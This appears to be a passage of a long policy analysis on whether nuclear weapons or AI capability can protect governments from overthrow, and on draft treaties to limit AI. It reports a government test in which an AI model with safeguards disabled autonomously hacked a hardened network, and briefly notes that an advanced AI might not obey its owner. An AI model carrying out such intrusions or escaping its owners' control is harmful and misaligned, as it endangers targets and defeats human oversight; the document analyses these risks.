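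Park and Kidron acknowledge all this but maintain that leaders still had a choice, citing Kim's regret as evidence. His regret shows that he saw the choice differently after North Korea had tested a bomb, but not that an Israeli leader in his position in 1994 would have attacked. Calling a leader "unwilling to bear the cost" may be another way of saying that the leader was "deterred."

If North Korea's artillery gave it time to finish the bomb, other governments will find it hard to do the same, because few have a rival's capital within range. That kind of threat may also be weakening. Elliott School's *Lost Seoul* (2025) describes research by Nicholas Anderson and Daryl Press finding that South Korea's military modernization and civil defense have greatly reduced the danger to Seoul.

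### A worked example of the choice

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how Libya's fate might change a government's decision. The government values its survival at 1 and everything else on the same scale, so a loss of 0.1 is as bad as a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of overthrow.

Suppose a government with finished weapons has a 0.9 chance of survival if it keeps them, but sanctions do it harm worth 0.1, so keeping them is worth 0.8. If it disarms, its chance of survival is 0.95 if the other side keeps its promise not to attack and 0.5 if the other side doesn't. Either way, the government also gains trade and aid worth 0.1, so disarming is worth 1.05 if the promise is kept and 0.6 if it is broken.

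Let *p* be the probability that the other side keeps its promise. Disarming is the better choice when

1.05*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) > 0.8,

which means that *p* must be above 0.44. If a broken promise leaves only a 0.2 chance of survival, disarming after a broken promise is worth 0.3, and the threshold rises to 0.67. The table adds two further variations.

| Assumptions | Keeping | Disarming, promise kept | Disarming, promise broken | Disarm if *p* is above |
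|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| A broken promise leaves a 0.2 chance of survival | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| The same, with benefits of 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| A broken promise leaves 0.2, but the weapons are unfinished and keeping the program gives only a 0.6 chance of survival | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Libya's fate can affect this decision in two ways. A government may conclude that a broken promise is deadlier than it had thought, which raises the threshold. It may also conclude that promises are less likely to last, which lowers its estimate of *p*. At the starting threshold of 0.44, a government that put *p* at 0.6 would disarm. After watching Gaddafi die, it might refuse because the threshold had risen to 0.67, even if it trusted the other side as much as before. It might also refuse because its estimate had fallen to 0.4, even if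 the threshold had not changed. If both changed, a negotiator would have to close the gap between 0.4 and 0.67.

Larger benefits would recover some of it, as the third row shows. Miller and Narang likewise advise paying more attention to inducements, since threats and sanctions did so little in North Korea's case. A state can also limit the damage a broken promise would do, as Iran did by keeping its centrifuges in 2015.

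The last row may matter most for countries without a bomb. If a government is likely to be attacked while building one, stopping can be the safer choice even if it has little trust in its enemies. Libya was arguably in this position in 2003. North Korea, which has finished warheads, is closer to the second row.

Governments make rough comparisons of this kind. According to Peck, who draws on Braut-Hegghammer's research, Libya studied the costs and benefits of its nuclear program in the late 1980s and 1990s, and officials concluded that conventional weapons suited its needs better. But nobody can measure *p*, and it can change with every American election.

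### What nuclear weapons cannot prevent

Nuclear weapons are little help to rulers who are losing power at home, a danger left out when the calculation about keeping weapons covers only what foreigners might do. The Soviet Union broke up with its enormous arsenal intact. South Africa's six bombs were useless against the movement to end apartheid. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, ordered his country's first nuclear tests in May 1998, and his own army overthrew him in October 1999.

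North Korea's government survived the famine of the 1990s before it had tested a nuclear bomb, so it must have had other means of controlling its people. Nuclear weapons may add to a ruler's problems at home if they bring sanctions that ruin the economy, as Libya's reformers argued before 2003. Nuclear weapons might have kept foreign aircraft out of Gaddafi's war with the rebels, but keeping aircraft out does not help a ruler whose army will not fight for him.

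### Why leaders overuse cases like Libya

Research on how leaders learn from history suggests that the lesson will spread further than the evidence justifies. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a standard 1976 work on misperception, argued that leaders notice how an event ended without looking carefully at what caused it. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, by Domsalla, quotes him as calling the resulting lessons "superficial and overgeneralized." Leaders also tend to pick one analogy without comparing several.

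Jervis thought an event shapes a leader's later views most if the leader lived through it, it came early in his career, it had important consequences for his country, and he knows few other cases. Kim Jong Un took power in December 2011, two months after Gaddafi's death. The timing fits Jervis's account well, but it doesn't prove what Kim thought.

Jervis also found that people see other governments' behavior as more planned and coordinated than it is. North Korea's claim that the 2003 deal with Libya was a trap looks like an example. *The Wrong Model* also finds no evidence for that claim.

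According to E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations*, the lessons that catch on usually have a single cause and take the form "if this, then that," with no conditions attached. They also do better when they flatter their audience and call for action. "If you disarm, they will overthrow you" fits the if-then form, and in Pyongyang it also makes the ruling family look wise. A more accurate version would have to mention a hostile power, the state of the weapons program, foreign allies and unrest at home, which would make it less likely to catch on.

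Such lessons may influence leaders' decisions, or leaders may cite them only to justify what they have already decided. Khong (1992) argues in *Analogies at War* that analogies do more than justify decisions. Using interviews and declassified documents, Khong shows that comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu shaped how American officials understood their options in Vietnam in 1965, and that the officials often used these comparisons poorly. Even an analogy that starts as an excuse can therefore influence what officials notice and which risks they take seriously.

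North Korea's choice of examples suggests something similar. Miller and Narang report that as the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korean officials justified their need for nuclear weapons by citing American military action in Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq. Afghanistan had never had a nuclear program to give up, but the United States had attacked all three countries, and none of them could hit back.

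## Whether AI capability could protect a government as nuclear weapons do

Some leaders already say their countries cannot safely do without AI. Whether it could protect a government from overthrow, as nuclear weapons seem to, depends on what it would do to an attacker and whether the attacker would know this in advance.

### What officials have said

On 10 April 2026, President Vladimir Putin told a government meeting that Russia's sovereignty and existence depended on keeping pace with global change, according to a paraphrase in *Putin orders major AI project* (2026), by the state broadcaster RT. The paraphrase refers to change in general. The state news agency TASS quoted Putin as saying that Russia could "guarantee security and defense capabilities" only with its own language models.

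At a conference on 26 November, Putin warned against a situation in which outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working," the newspaper Kommersant reported in Russian. He recalled that foreign partners had pulled out and left Russian enterprises in difficulty. He also said the countries leading in AI would be masters of the world, according to the news site Infox.

Russians have also compared AI with nuclear technology, but not as a deterrent. Putin has said that AI, like nuclear energy, brings both risks and benefits, and that banning it is impossible, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025). Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the state-controlled bank Sberbank, said that "AI is like a nuclear project" and that countries with their own language models were forming a new "nuclear club" (Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian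 tech boss* (2025)). The sensitive uses he named were public services, health care and education. He is not a government official, and Sberbank builds such models, so it gains if the state thinks it needs them.

Iran's late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, came closer to the Iraq and Libya lesson. In August 2024 he said Iran had to master the deeper layers of AI because other countries might set up "an IAEA-like body" and Iranians would have to ask its permission to use AI. The translation is from MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024), and Iran News Daily's *Leader Urges Iran’s Breakthrough in AI Technologies* reported the same warning. Khamenei expected outsiders to use regulation to hold Iran back, and he wanted Iran to have the technology first. He compared AI's future regulators with nuclear inspectors, but he did not compare AI itself with the bomb. Mohammad Reza Hasani Ahangar,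 a member of Iran's national AI council, told Iran Daily that the situation resembled the Industrial Revolution.

American officials tend to compare AI development with the effort to build the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," and a congressional commission that recommended a similar program to acquire advanced AI.

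None of these people says that AI would stop foreigners from overthrowing his government, as North Korea says nuclear weapons do. North Korea presents nuclear weapons as the only answer to foreign aggression, so its position leaves no obvious place for AI as a substitute.

Some analysts go further than the officials. Davidi writes in The Times of Israel that Iran views AI as a source of national power, "internal control, and future leverage" against its rivals. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes Russian models as instruments of the regime as well as commercial products. Both are interpretations by hostile outside observers. They are plausible, but they are not evidence that either government believes AI will keep outsiders from overthrowing it.

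### Threatening retaliation

A government without nuclear weapons might threaten to shut down an attacker's banks, hospitals or power grid. Until recently, such an attack required a large team of skilled hackers, but AI could make one possible for a country with few of them.

The best evidence that AI can do the work comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building and securing. The institute's earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one had none. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’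 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards matters little here, because a government with its own model could do the same. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit, since a country that had just attacked another would be on alert. A company's network is also a much smaller target than a national power system.

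Even a government that could do serious damage with AI would find it hard to use that ability as a threat. Most such attacks depend on a weakness that the target doesn't know about, and revealing the weakness to prove the threat is real would let the target repair it. Without that proof, the target has only the government's word. Nuclear tests avoid this problem because they demonstrate the weapon without showing other countries how to protect themselves from it.

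The government could demonstrate its skill on a less important target. That would show its general ability, but not that it could break into the systems its enemy cares about most, and it would put potential targets on guard. The British test put them on guard on a small scale. After the results came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

A believable threat may also be too small to deter an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that overthrowing a government is worth 10 to an attacker. If nuclear retaliation would do 1,000 in damage, even a 5 percent chance of it means an expected loss of 50, so the attacker does not attack. If a retaliatory cyberattack would do 20 in damage and has a 30 percent chance of working, the expected loss is only 6, so the attacker goes ahead. To deter the attacker, the government would have to convince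 it that the chance was above 50 percent, and the need for secrecy makes that very difficult.

### Strengthening defense and warning

AI can sort satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages much faster than people. A government might use it to detect preparations for an invasion, to find weaknesses in its own software or to aim its air defenses.

The most striking wartime evidence so far is about the use of AI in attacks. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026) says that strikes involving AI killed as many as 17 senior Iranian officials and officers by 3 March 2026. The Pentagon's Maven system, which combines imagery, location data and intercepted communications, reportedly identified many of the targets that the United States hit. Outsiders cannot easily check how much difference AI made. Peter Asaro, an AI and robotics expert interviewed by AFP, inferred from the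 large number of targets and the seemingly very short planning phase that the attackers had used AI (Malay Mail (2026)).

A threatened government usually has fewer satellites and aircraft than the country it fears. Giving both sides the same AI would therefore probably help the attacker more, because the attacker has more data to give it and more weapons to aim. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken lists "leadership groups" among the moving targets that AI now makes it possible to track, and those are the people a survival guarantee is supposed to protect.

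AI can also help people hide. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute notes that Russia and Ukraine both use many decoys that look like real equipment to cameras and radar. The essay predicts that AI will improve such deception, for example by inserting false images into a satellite feed. This could make an attack slower and less certain to succeed, but an attacker that still expects to win may accept wasting some missiles.

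A leader can also hide by simpler means. The Russian authorities shut down most mobile internet in Moscow from 6 to 24 March 2026, causing considerable disruption to the metro and shops. According to Global Voices, some Ukrainian sources linked the shutdown to fear of AI-assisted targeting, while the Kremlin said only that it was for security. If the Ukrainian sources are right, Russia protected its leadership from a rival's AI by cutting off mobile internet.

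### Protecting a nuclear deterrent

AI could also help a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains why this is hard today. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, hit every silo, act before the other side could launch on warning, and shoot down any surviving missiles. It would also have to be willing to kill tens of millions of people with fallout. Pimpale argues that these tasks are physically possible but have always cost too much.

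Pimpale thinks AI could make military equipment cheaper by the mid-2030s by doing most of the design and engineering work that makes it expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, the defender gains the advantage. The country with the better AI could also afford many more radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths to tens of thousands.

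The example assumes that the interceptor becomes 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in costs, which would bring its price level with the missile's. Even the tenfold fall looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, production takes 31 to 51 percent of spending, so even if AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall only to between about a third and a half of current levels. Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of engineering. For example, a device satellites use for orientation can sell for over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

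Submarines and launchers could also become harder to find. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and it expects any decisive lead in this contest to be brief and hard to recognize. Bracken likewise argues that no technological advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or counter it.

Still, a nuclear state has a good reason to keep up in AI. If it falls far behind, it can build more launchers, but each might cost more to build than its rival pays to destroy it. North Korea, with perhaps 60 warheads, has far fewer weapons to hide than Russia, and good AI could help it conceal them and recognize an attack in time. This seems the most convincing way AI could keep a government safe, but the deterrent would still be the nuclear weapons.

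AI could also, in theory, launch the retaliation. The Modern War Institute essay describes North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation as a possible sign of interest in full automation. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else. The law could equally mean that officers have standing orders to retaliate.

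### Making other countries dependent

A government whose AI runs other countries' hospitals, banks and armies might be safer because those countries would suffer if the government fell. It could also threaten to cut off their access to the AI.

Washington's June 2026 order cutting off Anthropic's best models showed how much power a supplier has. Leicht says in *The Moonshot* that the Trump administration was responding to a domestic cybersecurity worry and had not seriously considered the effect on its allies. If a cutoff that was not aimed at allies can cause so much alarm, a deliberate one could do more.

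But other countries' dependence on AI protects only the governments that supply it, and the main supplier is the United States, the country that threatened governments most often fear. North Korea and Iran have no AI that anyone else depends on. Dependence also gives customers a reason to seek alternatives, as Putin's remark about the button shows. And trade offers little protection in a crisis. Libya sold oil to Italy and France, but both joined the air campaign against Gaddafi in 2011.

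Taiwan may be the best candidate for such protection, because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips. The United States would lose a great deal if war destroyed TSMC's factories. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* predicts that a few firms' dominance of the chip industry will be temporary, since Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up.

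### Controlling the population

AI might help protect a ruler from his own people or army, against whom nuclear weapons are of little use. Software can identify protesters in a crowd, read far more messages than human censors could, and perhaps detect when officers begin to meet unusually often. If Gaddafi had been able to arrest the organizers in Benghazi before the revolt spread, NATO might have had no rebel army to support.

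Governments already use AI in this way. An investigation by Le Monde and Forbidden Stories, described by Global Voices, found that Iran had acquired FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, for use against protests. In Moscow, the same kind of system has helped police identify protesters and, since the invasion of Ukraine, men avoiding conscription. *Decrypting Iran's AI-Enhanced Operations in Cyberspace* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) reports that Iran began adding AI to its domestic surveillance after recent uprisings.

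This surveillance did not stop large protests from spreading across Iran in late December 2025, though nobody can tell whether they would have been larger without it. Even when protesters are identified, police or soldiers still have to arrest them, and a ruler falls when those forces stop obeying. The idea that AI could prevent coups is mostly conjecture.

Surveillance can make a ruler less safe from foreign enemies. An enemy that hacks the cameras police use to watch demonstrators can also track the leadership's cars. Successful repression may also become a reason for intervention, as Gaddafi's violence did in 2011. However, facial recognition is cheap and does not need frontier AI, so a poor government can have it without matching the United States or China in AI.

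### How AI compares with a nuclear arsenal

The table compares the two on the properties that make a nuclear arsenal such a good deterrent.

| Property | Nuclear arsenal | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government show it? | Yes, with a test | Only in part, because revealing a cyberattack lets the target prepare |
| Does it survive a first strike? | Yes, if some weapons are hidden or mobile | Copies of a model can, but large data centers probably can't |
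| Is the damage certain? | Nearly, for any weapon that gets through | No, because defenders may block the attack or repair the damage |
| Does a small amount suffice? | Yes, since one bomb can destroy a city | Usually not, because its value depends on what rivals have |
| Does it keep its value as rivals advance? | Mostly | No, unless the government keeps advancing too |

Showing an AI capability would be hard even without the need to keep attacks secret. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive fallout on paper filters. The Modern War Institute essay uses this example to argue that no comparable signal will mark the arrival of a much more powerful AI. It also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised Americans with a strong model that had cost relatively little. A government could publish test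 scores, but its enemies might not believe them.

AI may do better at surviving an attack. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can be copied to many hidden places. Running the model takes specialized chips and electricity, but the low cost of the British test runs suggests that a few cyberattacks would not need a large data center. If the government lost its main data centers, it could probably still use its existing models but could no longer train better ones.

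A government might partly overcome each of these difficulties by hiding copies, preparing many attacks and building a general reputation for skill. The need to have a lot of AI and keep improving it is much harder to overcome. AI Frontiers calls the strategic value of a first nuclear weapon "binary," since a country either has one or does not, and even an old, crude bomb matters enormously. The value of AI instead rises gradually with its performance, so a mediocre model is useful to a government but does not deter a rival that has a better one.

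A bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would still destroy the center of a city today, but the British tests show that AI capability loses value quickly. In April 2026 the institute reported the first model able to take over its small, weakly defended network. By December two models could take over a hardened one. Vedyakhin estimated in 2025 that Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China. If that is still true, Russia would have roughly the April level of skill when its rivals had the December level. Those rivals could already have used their better models to find and repair the weaknesses that Russia's models might exploit.

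The governments most afraid of overthrow are usually weaker than their enemies. Nuclear weapons suit these governments because they don't need to match the other side's arsenal. North Korea could become safer with a few dozen warheads while the United States had thousands. To gain similar protection from AI, North Korea would have to keep pace with much richer countries indefinitely.

Superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, might be an exception. AI Frontiers accepts that it could give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. The Modern War Institute essay mentions a report that compares the sole owner of such a system to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But superintelligence would protect only the country that built it first, which is unlikely to be one that now fears overthrow, and would put every other country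 in more danger.

### AI latency as a middle course

A country that cannot lead in AI could still prepare to manage without foreign systems. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, call this AI latency. They take the idea from Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium and industry to make them quickly. They argue that Europe doesn't need its own frontier model as long as it could build a "good enough" one soon after losing access to the best.

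They reject the two more common proposals. Building an independent European digital industry would cost an estimated $300 billion and take ten years, which they consider unaffordable. Simply adopting American AI as fast as possible makes economic sense but leaves nothing to fall back on. Their plan has five parts:

- a permanent laboratory that adapts open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use;
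- shared data and compute on European soil;
- engineers who understand every stage of building and running a model;
- governments that regularly practice switching between suppliers;
- an agreement on what counts as a crisis, similar to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which commits members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

Ward-Jackson and McBride say this would bring "long-term resilience and deterrence." The claim about resilience is more plausible than the one about deterrence. AI latency might deter a supplier from cutting off a customer, because the supplier gains less if the customer can soon replace what it has lost. It would do little to deter an invasion, but it also seems less likely than nuclear latency to provoke one, since adapting published models looks like ordinary business.

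But AI latency needs constant renewal. Japan's plutonium will still be usable in ten years, whereas a model that is good enough today may be nearly useless by then. The plan also relies on other countries to keep publishing strong models. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, doubts that governments will allow this as the models become more dangerous. Washington eventually accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company could show that the model refused dangerous requests. Leicht says this approach will never work for open models. Europe could keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated.

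### Whether middle powers should build their own frontier models

The argument for going further than latency assumes that the best AI will bring decisive military and economic power and that the United States will not be a reliable supplier. If both assumptions are true, Leicht argues in *The Moonshot*, a country either owns a frontier system or is "at the mercy" of those who do. Leicht is skeptical of projects to acquire one but thinks skeptics have dismissed the possibility too quickly, and describes what such a project would require.

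No middle power could build this capability alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia. Its project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would go to about 3 million advanced chips and the data centers to hold them, which would use 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy out much of the members' existing AI industry. Governments would have to provide most of the money at first, although they would own a valuable company if the project succeeded. Leicht admits these figures could be far off but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

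The project would face difficulties besides money. Companies with far more experience are struggling to stay near the frontier, and Elon Musk's xAI has rented computing power to Anthropic. The members would also have to keep agreeing for years while the United States tried to separate them, for instance by offering one of them data centers and an exemption from export controls. The project would also need the kind of chips for which an American company, NVIDIA, dominates the market. In its early years it would therefore depend on the United States, even though it was meant to avoid that dependence. A government building a nuclear weapon is similarly exposed until the weapon is finished.

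Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Those guarantees already provide the protection that AI is supposed to offer, and they are more dependable than an untested laboratory, so the three countries would be foolish to risk them.

Leicht still thinks allies of the United States should negotiate secure access and make the American industry depend on them in turn. Vedyakhin, who has an interest in promoting a Russian competitor, says it would now be "extremely costly, almost impossible" for newcomers to join the leaders. For a government worried about a cutoff, latency looks like better value than a frontier project. A frontier project makes more sense for a government convinced that AI will decide who dominates the world, but it would still be spending hundreds of billions of dollars with no guarantee of success.

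### The case against the nuclear analogy

Many scholars object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Gibbons argues that the comparison has become common in government and is misdirecting policy. Gibbons also argues that earlier critics have paid too little attention to three parts of it: who commands the technology, how safety works, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project.

The American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons writes that the heads of AI companies have a similar personal power because they decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a powerful capability that its makers release to the public and users can improve.

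Gibbons finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with the present rule, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Gibbons wants the US government to have the space and time to deal with AI's dangers, but it is unlikely to give itself that time if it believes it is running a second Manhattan Project.

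This criticism also bears on whether AI could guarantee a government's survival. A government commands its nuclear weapons, but private companies own most of the best AI, and they may have customers and staff in the countries the government wants to threaten. The Modern War Institute essay adds that an advanced AI might not do what its owner intends. Cold War governments mainly had to control the people who handled their nuclear weapons, but a ruler who relied on AI for protection would also have to control the AI itself.

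Besides the difference between binary and gradual value, AI Frontiers points out that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, the scarce materials that let governments control who gets a bomb. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced ones into China, and better methods can reduce the number a developer needs. If governments can't control who gets AI by controlling chips, a capability that protected one government would soon be available to its enemies.

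Others object to describing AI development as a race that somebody wins. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) says that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon or a moon landing, is not a project with a clear endpoint. An article in Lawfare also objects that the word "race" makes readers assume a finish line. AI has no equivalent of the first nuclear test, after which North Korea was no longer just an aspiring nuclear state.

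*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach and conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

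AI is a poor substitute for nuclear weapons, as the critics argue, but governments may act before scholars agree on this. Pimpale expects that if major powers merely believe AI threatens their nuclear forces, they will have reason to build more weapons and allow themselves less time to decide whether to launch them.

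## What the lesson would mean for agreements to limit AI

AI is a poor substitute for nuclear weapons, but a government that sees AI as protection would still judge any proposal to limit it partly by what happened to Saddam and Gaddafi. How well the comparison fits depends on what the agreement would require of governments.

### What one draft agreement would require

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the full text of a possible agreement. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

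The draft bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so countries would have to stop training new models as large as some they already had, though they could keep using the old ones. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient or chips more powerful.

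Members would have 120 days to move their AI chips into declared facilities. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, but inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, and members would have to switch off any whose use the inspectors could not verify. If the agreement's council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the member would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

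Countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and they could also face force. If credible evidence showed that any country was working toward superintelligence, a member could take "protective actions," which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Under the draft, anyone who breaks its training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, even if the model is meant for running hospitals.

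Force is meant to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, and members may not use it as "a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change" or wider military aims. A council, at first only the United States and China, would review each attack. But the council acts by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for such actions: the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq obstructed UN inspectors, and the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states do use force in this way, but they would hardly encourage a government to comply. Iraq had no banned weapons left when it was bombed, and the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader within nine months of the 2025 strikes.

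### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to attack one another's AI projects even if they never sign an agreement. Other states would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because the rival could use it to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They would begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then move to open cyberattacks and perhaps missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to produce a standoff in which no state dares to try for superintelligence. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

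Hendrycks and colleagues add that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that without a threat of force, governments will break their treaties. Such coercion needs an assurance as well as a threat. A government has to believe that if it opens its data centers to inspectors, its rivals won't sabotage them.

It would be hard to promise governments that they won't be attacked if they limit their AI projects. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. This uncertainty may deter a government from racing ahead, but a government trying to comply also cannot tell how much restraint is enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low under an agreed halt. It lists how to design believable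 non-aggression promises as a question that still needs research.

### A middle power told to surrender its chips

A hypothetical country without nuclear weapons has a data center with 20,000 H100s. It stayed out of the MIRI agreement because it did not want foreign inspectors, and it has trained a model for its hospitals and tax office that exceeds the agreement's limit. The United States and China tell it to hand over the chips or they will bomb the building.

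The government gives in and hands over 19,400 chips, but sales records show that it bought 20,000. Officials say the other 600 broke and went to a scrapyard. The draft requires members to treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, but this country threw its chips away before it had any reason to keep proof. Like Iraq, it cannot prove that it no longer has what is missing. Under the draft's assumptions, 600 H100s could complete a training run at the legal limit in about 20 days, so the inspectors cannot ignore the missing chips.

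Inspectors' chances of finding the missing chips would depend on how the government had stored them. According to Scher and colleagues, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and power use, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Six hundred chips spread over ten buildings, or about 60 in each, would fall into that last group. The problem would shrink a little over time, since AI chips usually last only a few years. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so the chips that still worked could do more.

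Copied weights are a much harder problem. UNSCOM could at least try to account for every bomb, but nobody can account for every copy of a file. A large model fits on a few portable drives, and deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. An official who is 80 percent sure that a country has kept a copy, and who thinks inspectors would find it only 5 percent of the time, should still be 79 percent sure after they find nothing.

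The draft says an attack should end when the agreement's members certify that the forbidden work has ceased, when they verify that the country has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides the threat is over. A country that cannot prove it has nothing left would therefore depend on the attacker's judgment.

A country that satisfied the inspectors would then face Libya's problem of how to stay safe afterward. The ban on regime change would offer some protection, but the Security Council's limits on the use of force in Libya did not save Gaddafi. The draft also contains no promise to defend a country that has complied. Scher and colleagues mention "security" among the benefits that might persuade countries to join but do not say what kind.

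Still, giving up the data center would not make the country much easier to invade, because the data center could not have stopped an invasion. The country would lose the ability to train its own models, would probably depend on foreign suppliers for some public services, and might find it harder to defend its networks. That would weaken it in a crisis, but much less than losing a finished bomb would. Similarly, the program Gaddafi gave up would probably not have protected him by 2011. The greater danger for this imaginary government comes while other countries still suspect that it is hiding something.

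### Stopping, opening up and handing over

The country in the example faced the harshest of three demands that an agreement might make. The table compares them.

| Demand | What the government keeps | Main risk to the government | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the present level | Its chips, models and staff | Rivals continue in secret and pull ahead | North Korea's plutonium freeze, 1994 |
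| Accept inspection | The same, with less secrecy | Inspectors help an enemy find targets, or are never satisfied | Iraq in the 1990s |
| Hand over chips and models | Its staff, and perhaps hidden copies | It has to rely on other countries' promises | Libya, 2003 |

A nuclear state risks little by freezing its arsenal, because its existing warheads still deter attack. Freezing AI development is riskier because existing systems lose value as rivals advance, so a government can safely stop only if its rivals stop too. Even a freeze that every state observed would preserve their current ranking. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a precedent, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One of the studies it reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American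 dominance permanent.

Inspection leaves a government with its capability but gives other countries a close look at it. The draft tries to limit what they learn by allowing less physical access at sensitive sites and forbidding inspectors to take data away. However, it also requires the agreement's technical staff to pass everything they learn to the United States and China. A government that fears either country would be giving its enemy a list of its data centers. Saddam had a similar fear about UN inspectors. Weaker states might have preferred an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, would have approved surprise inspections by majority vote.

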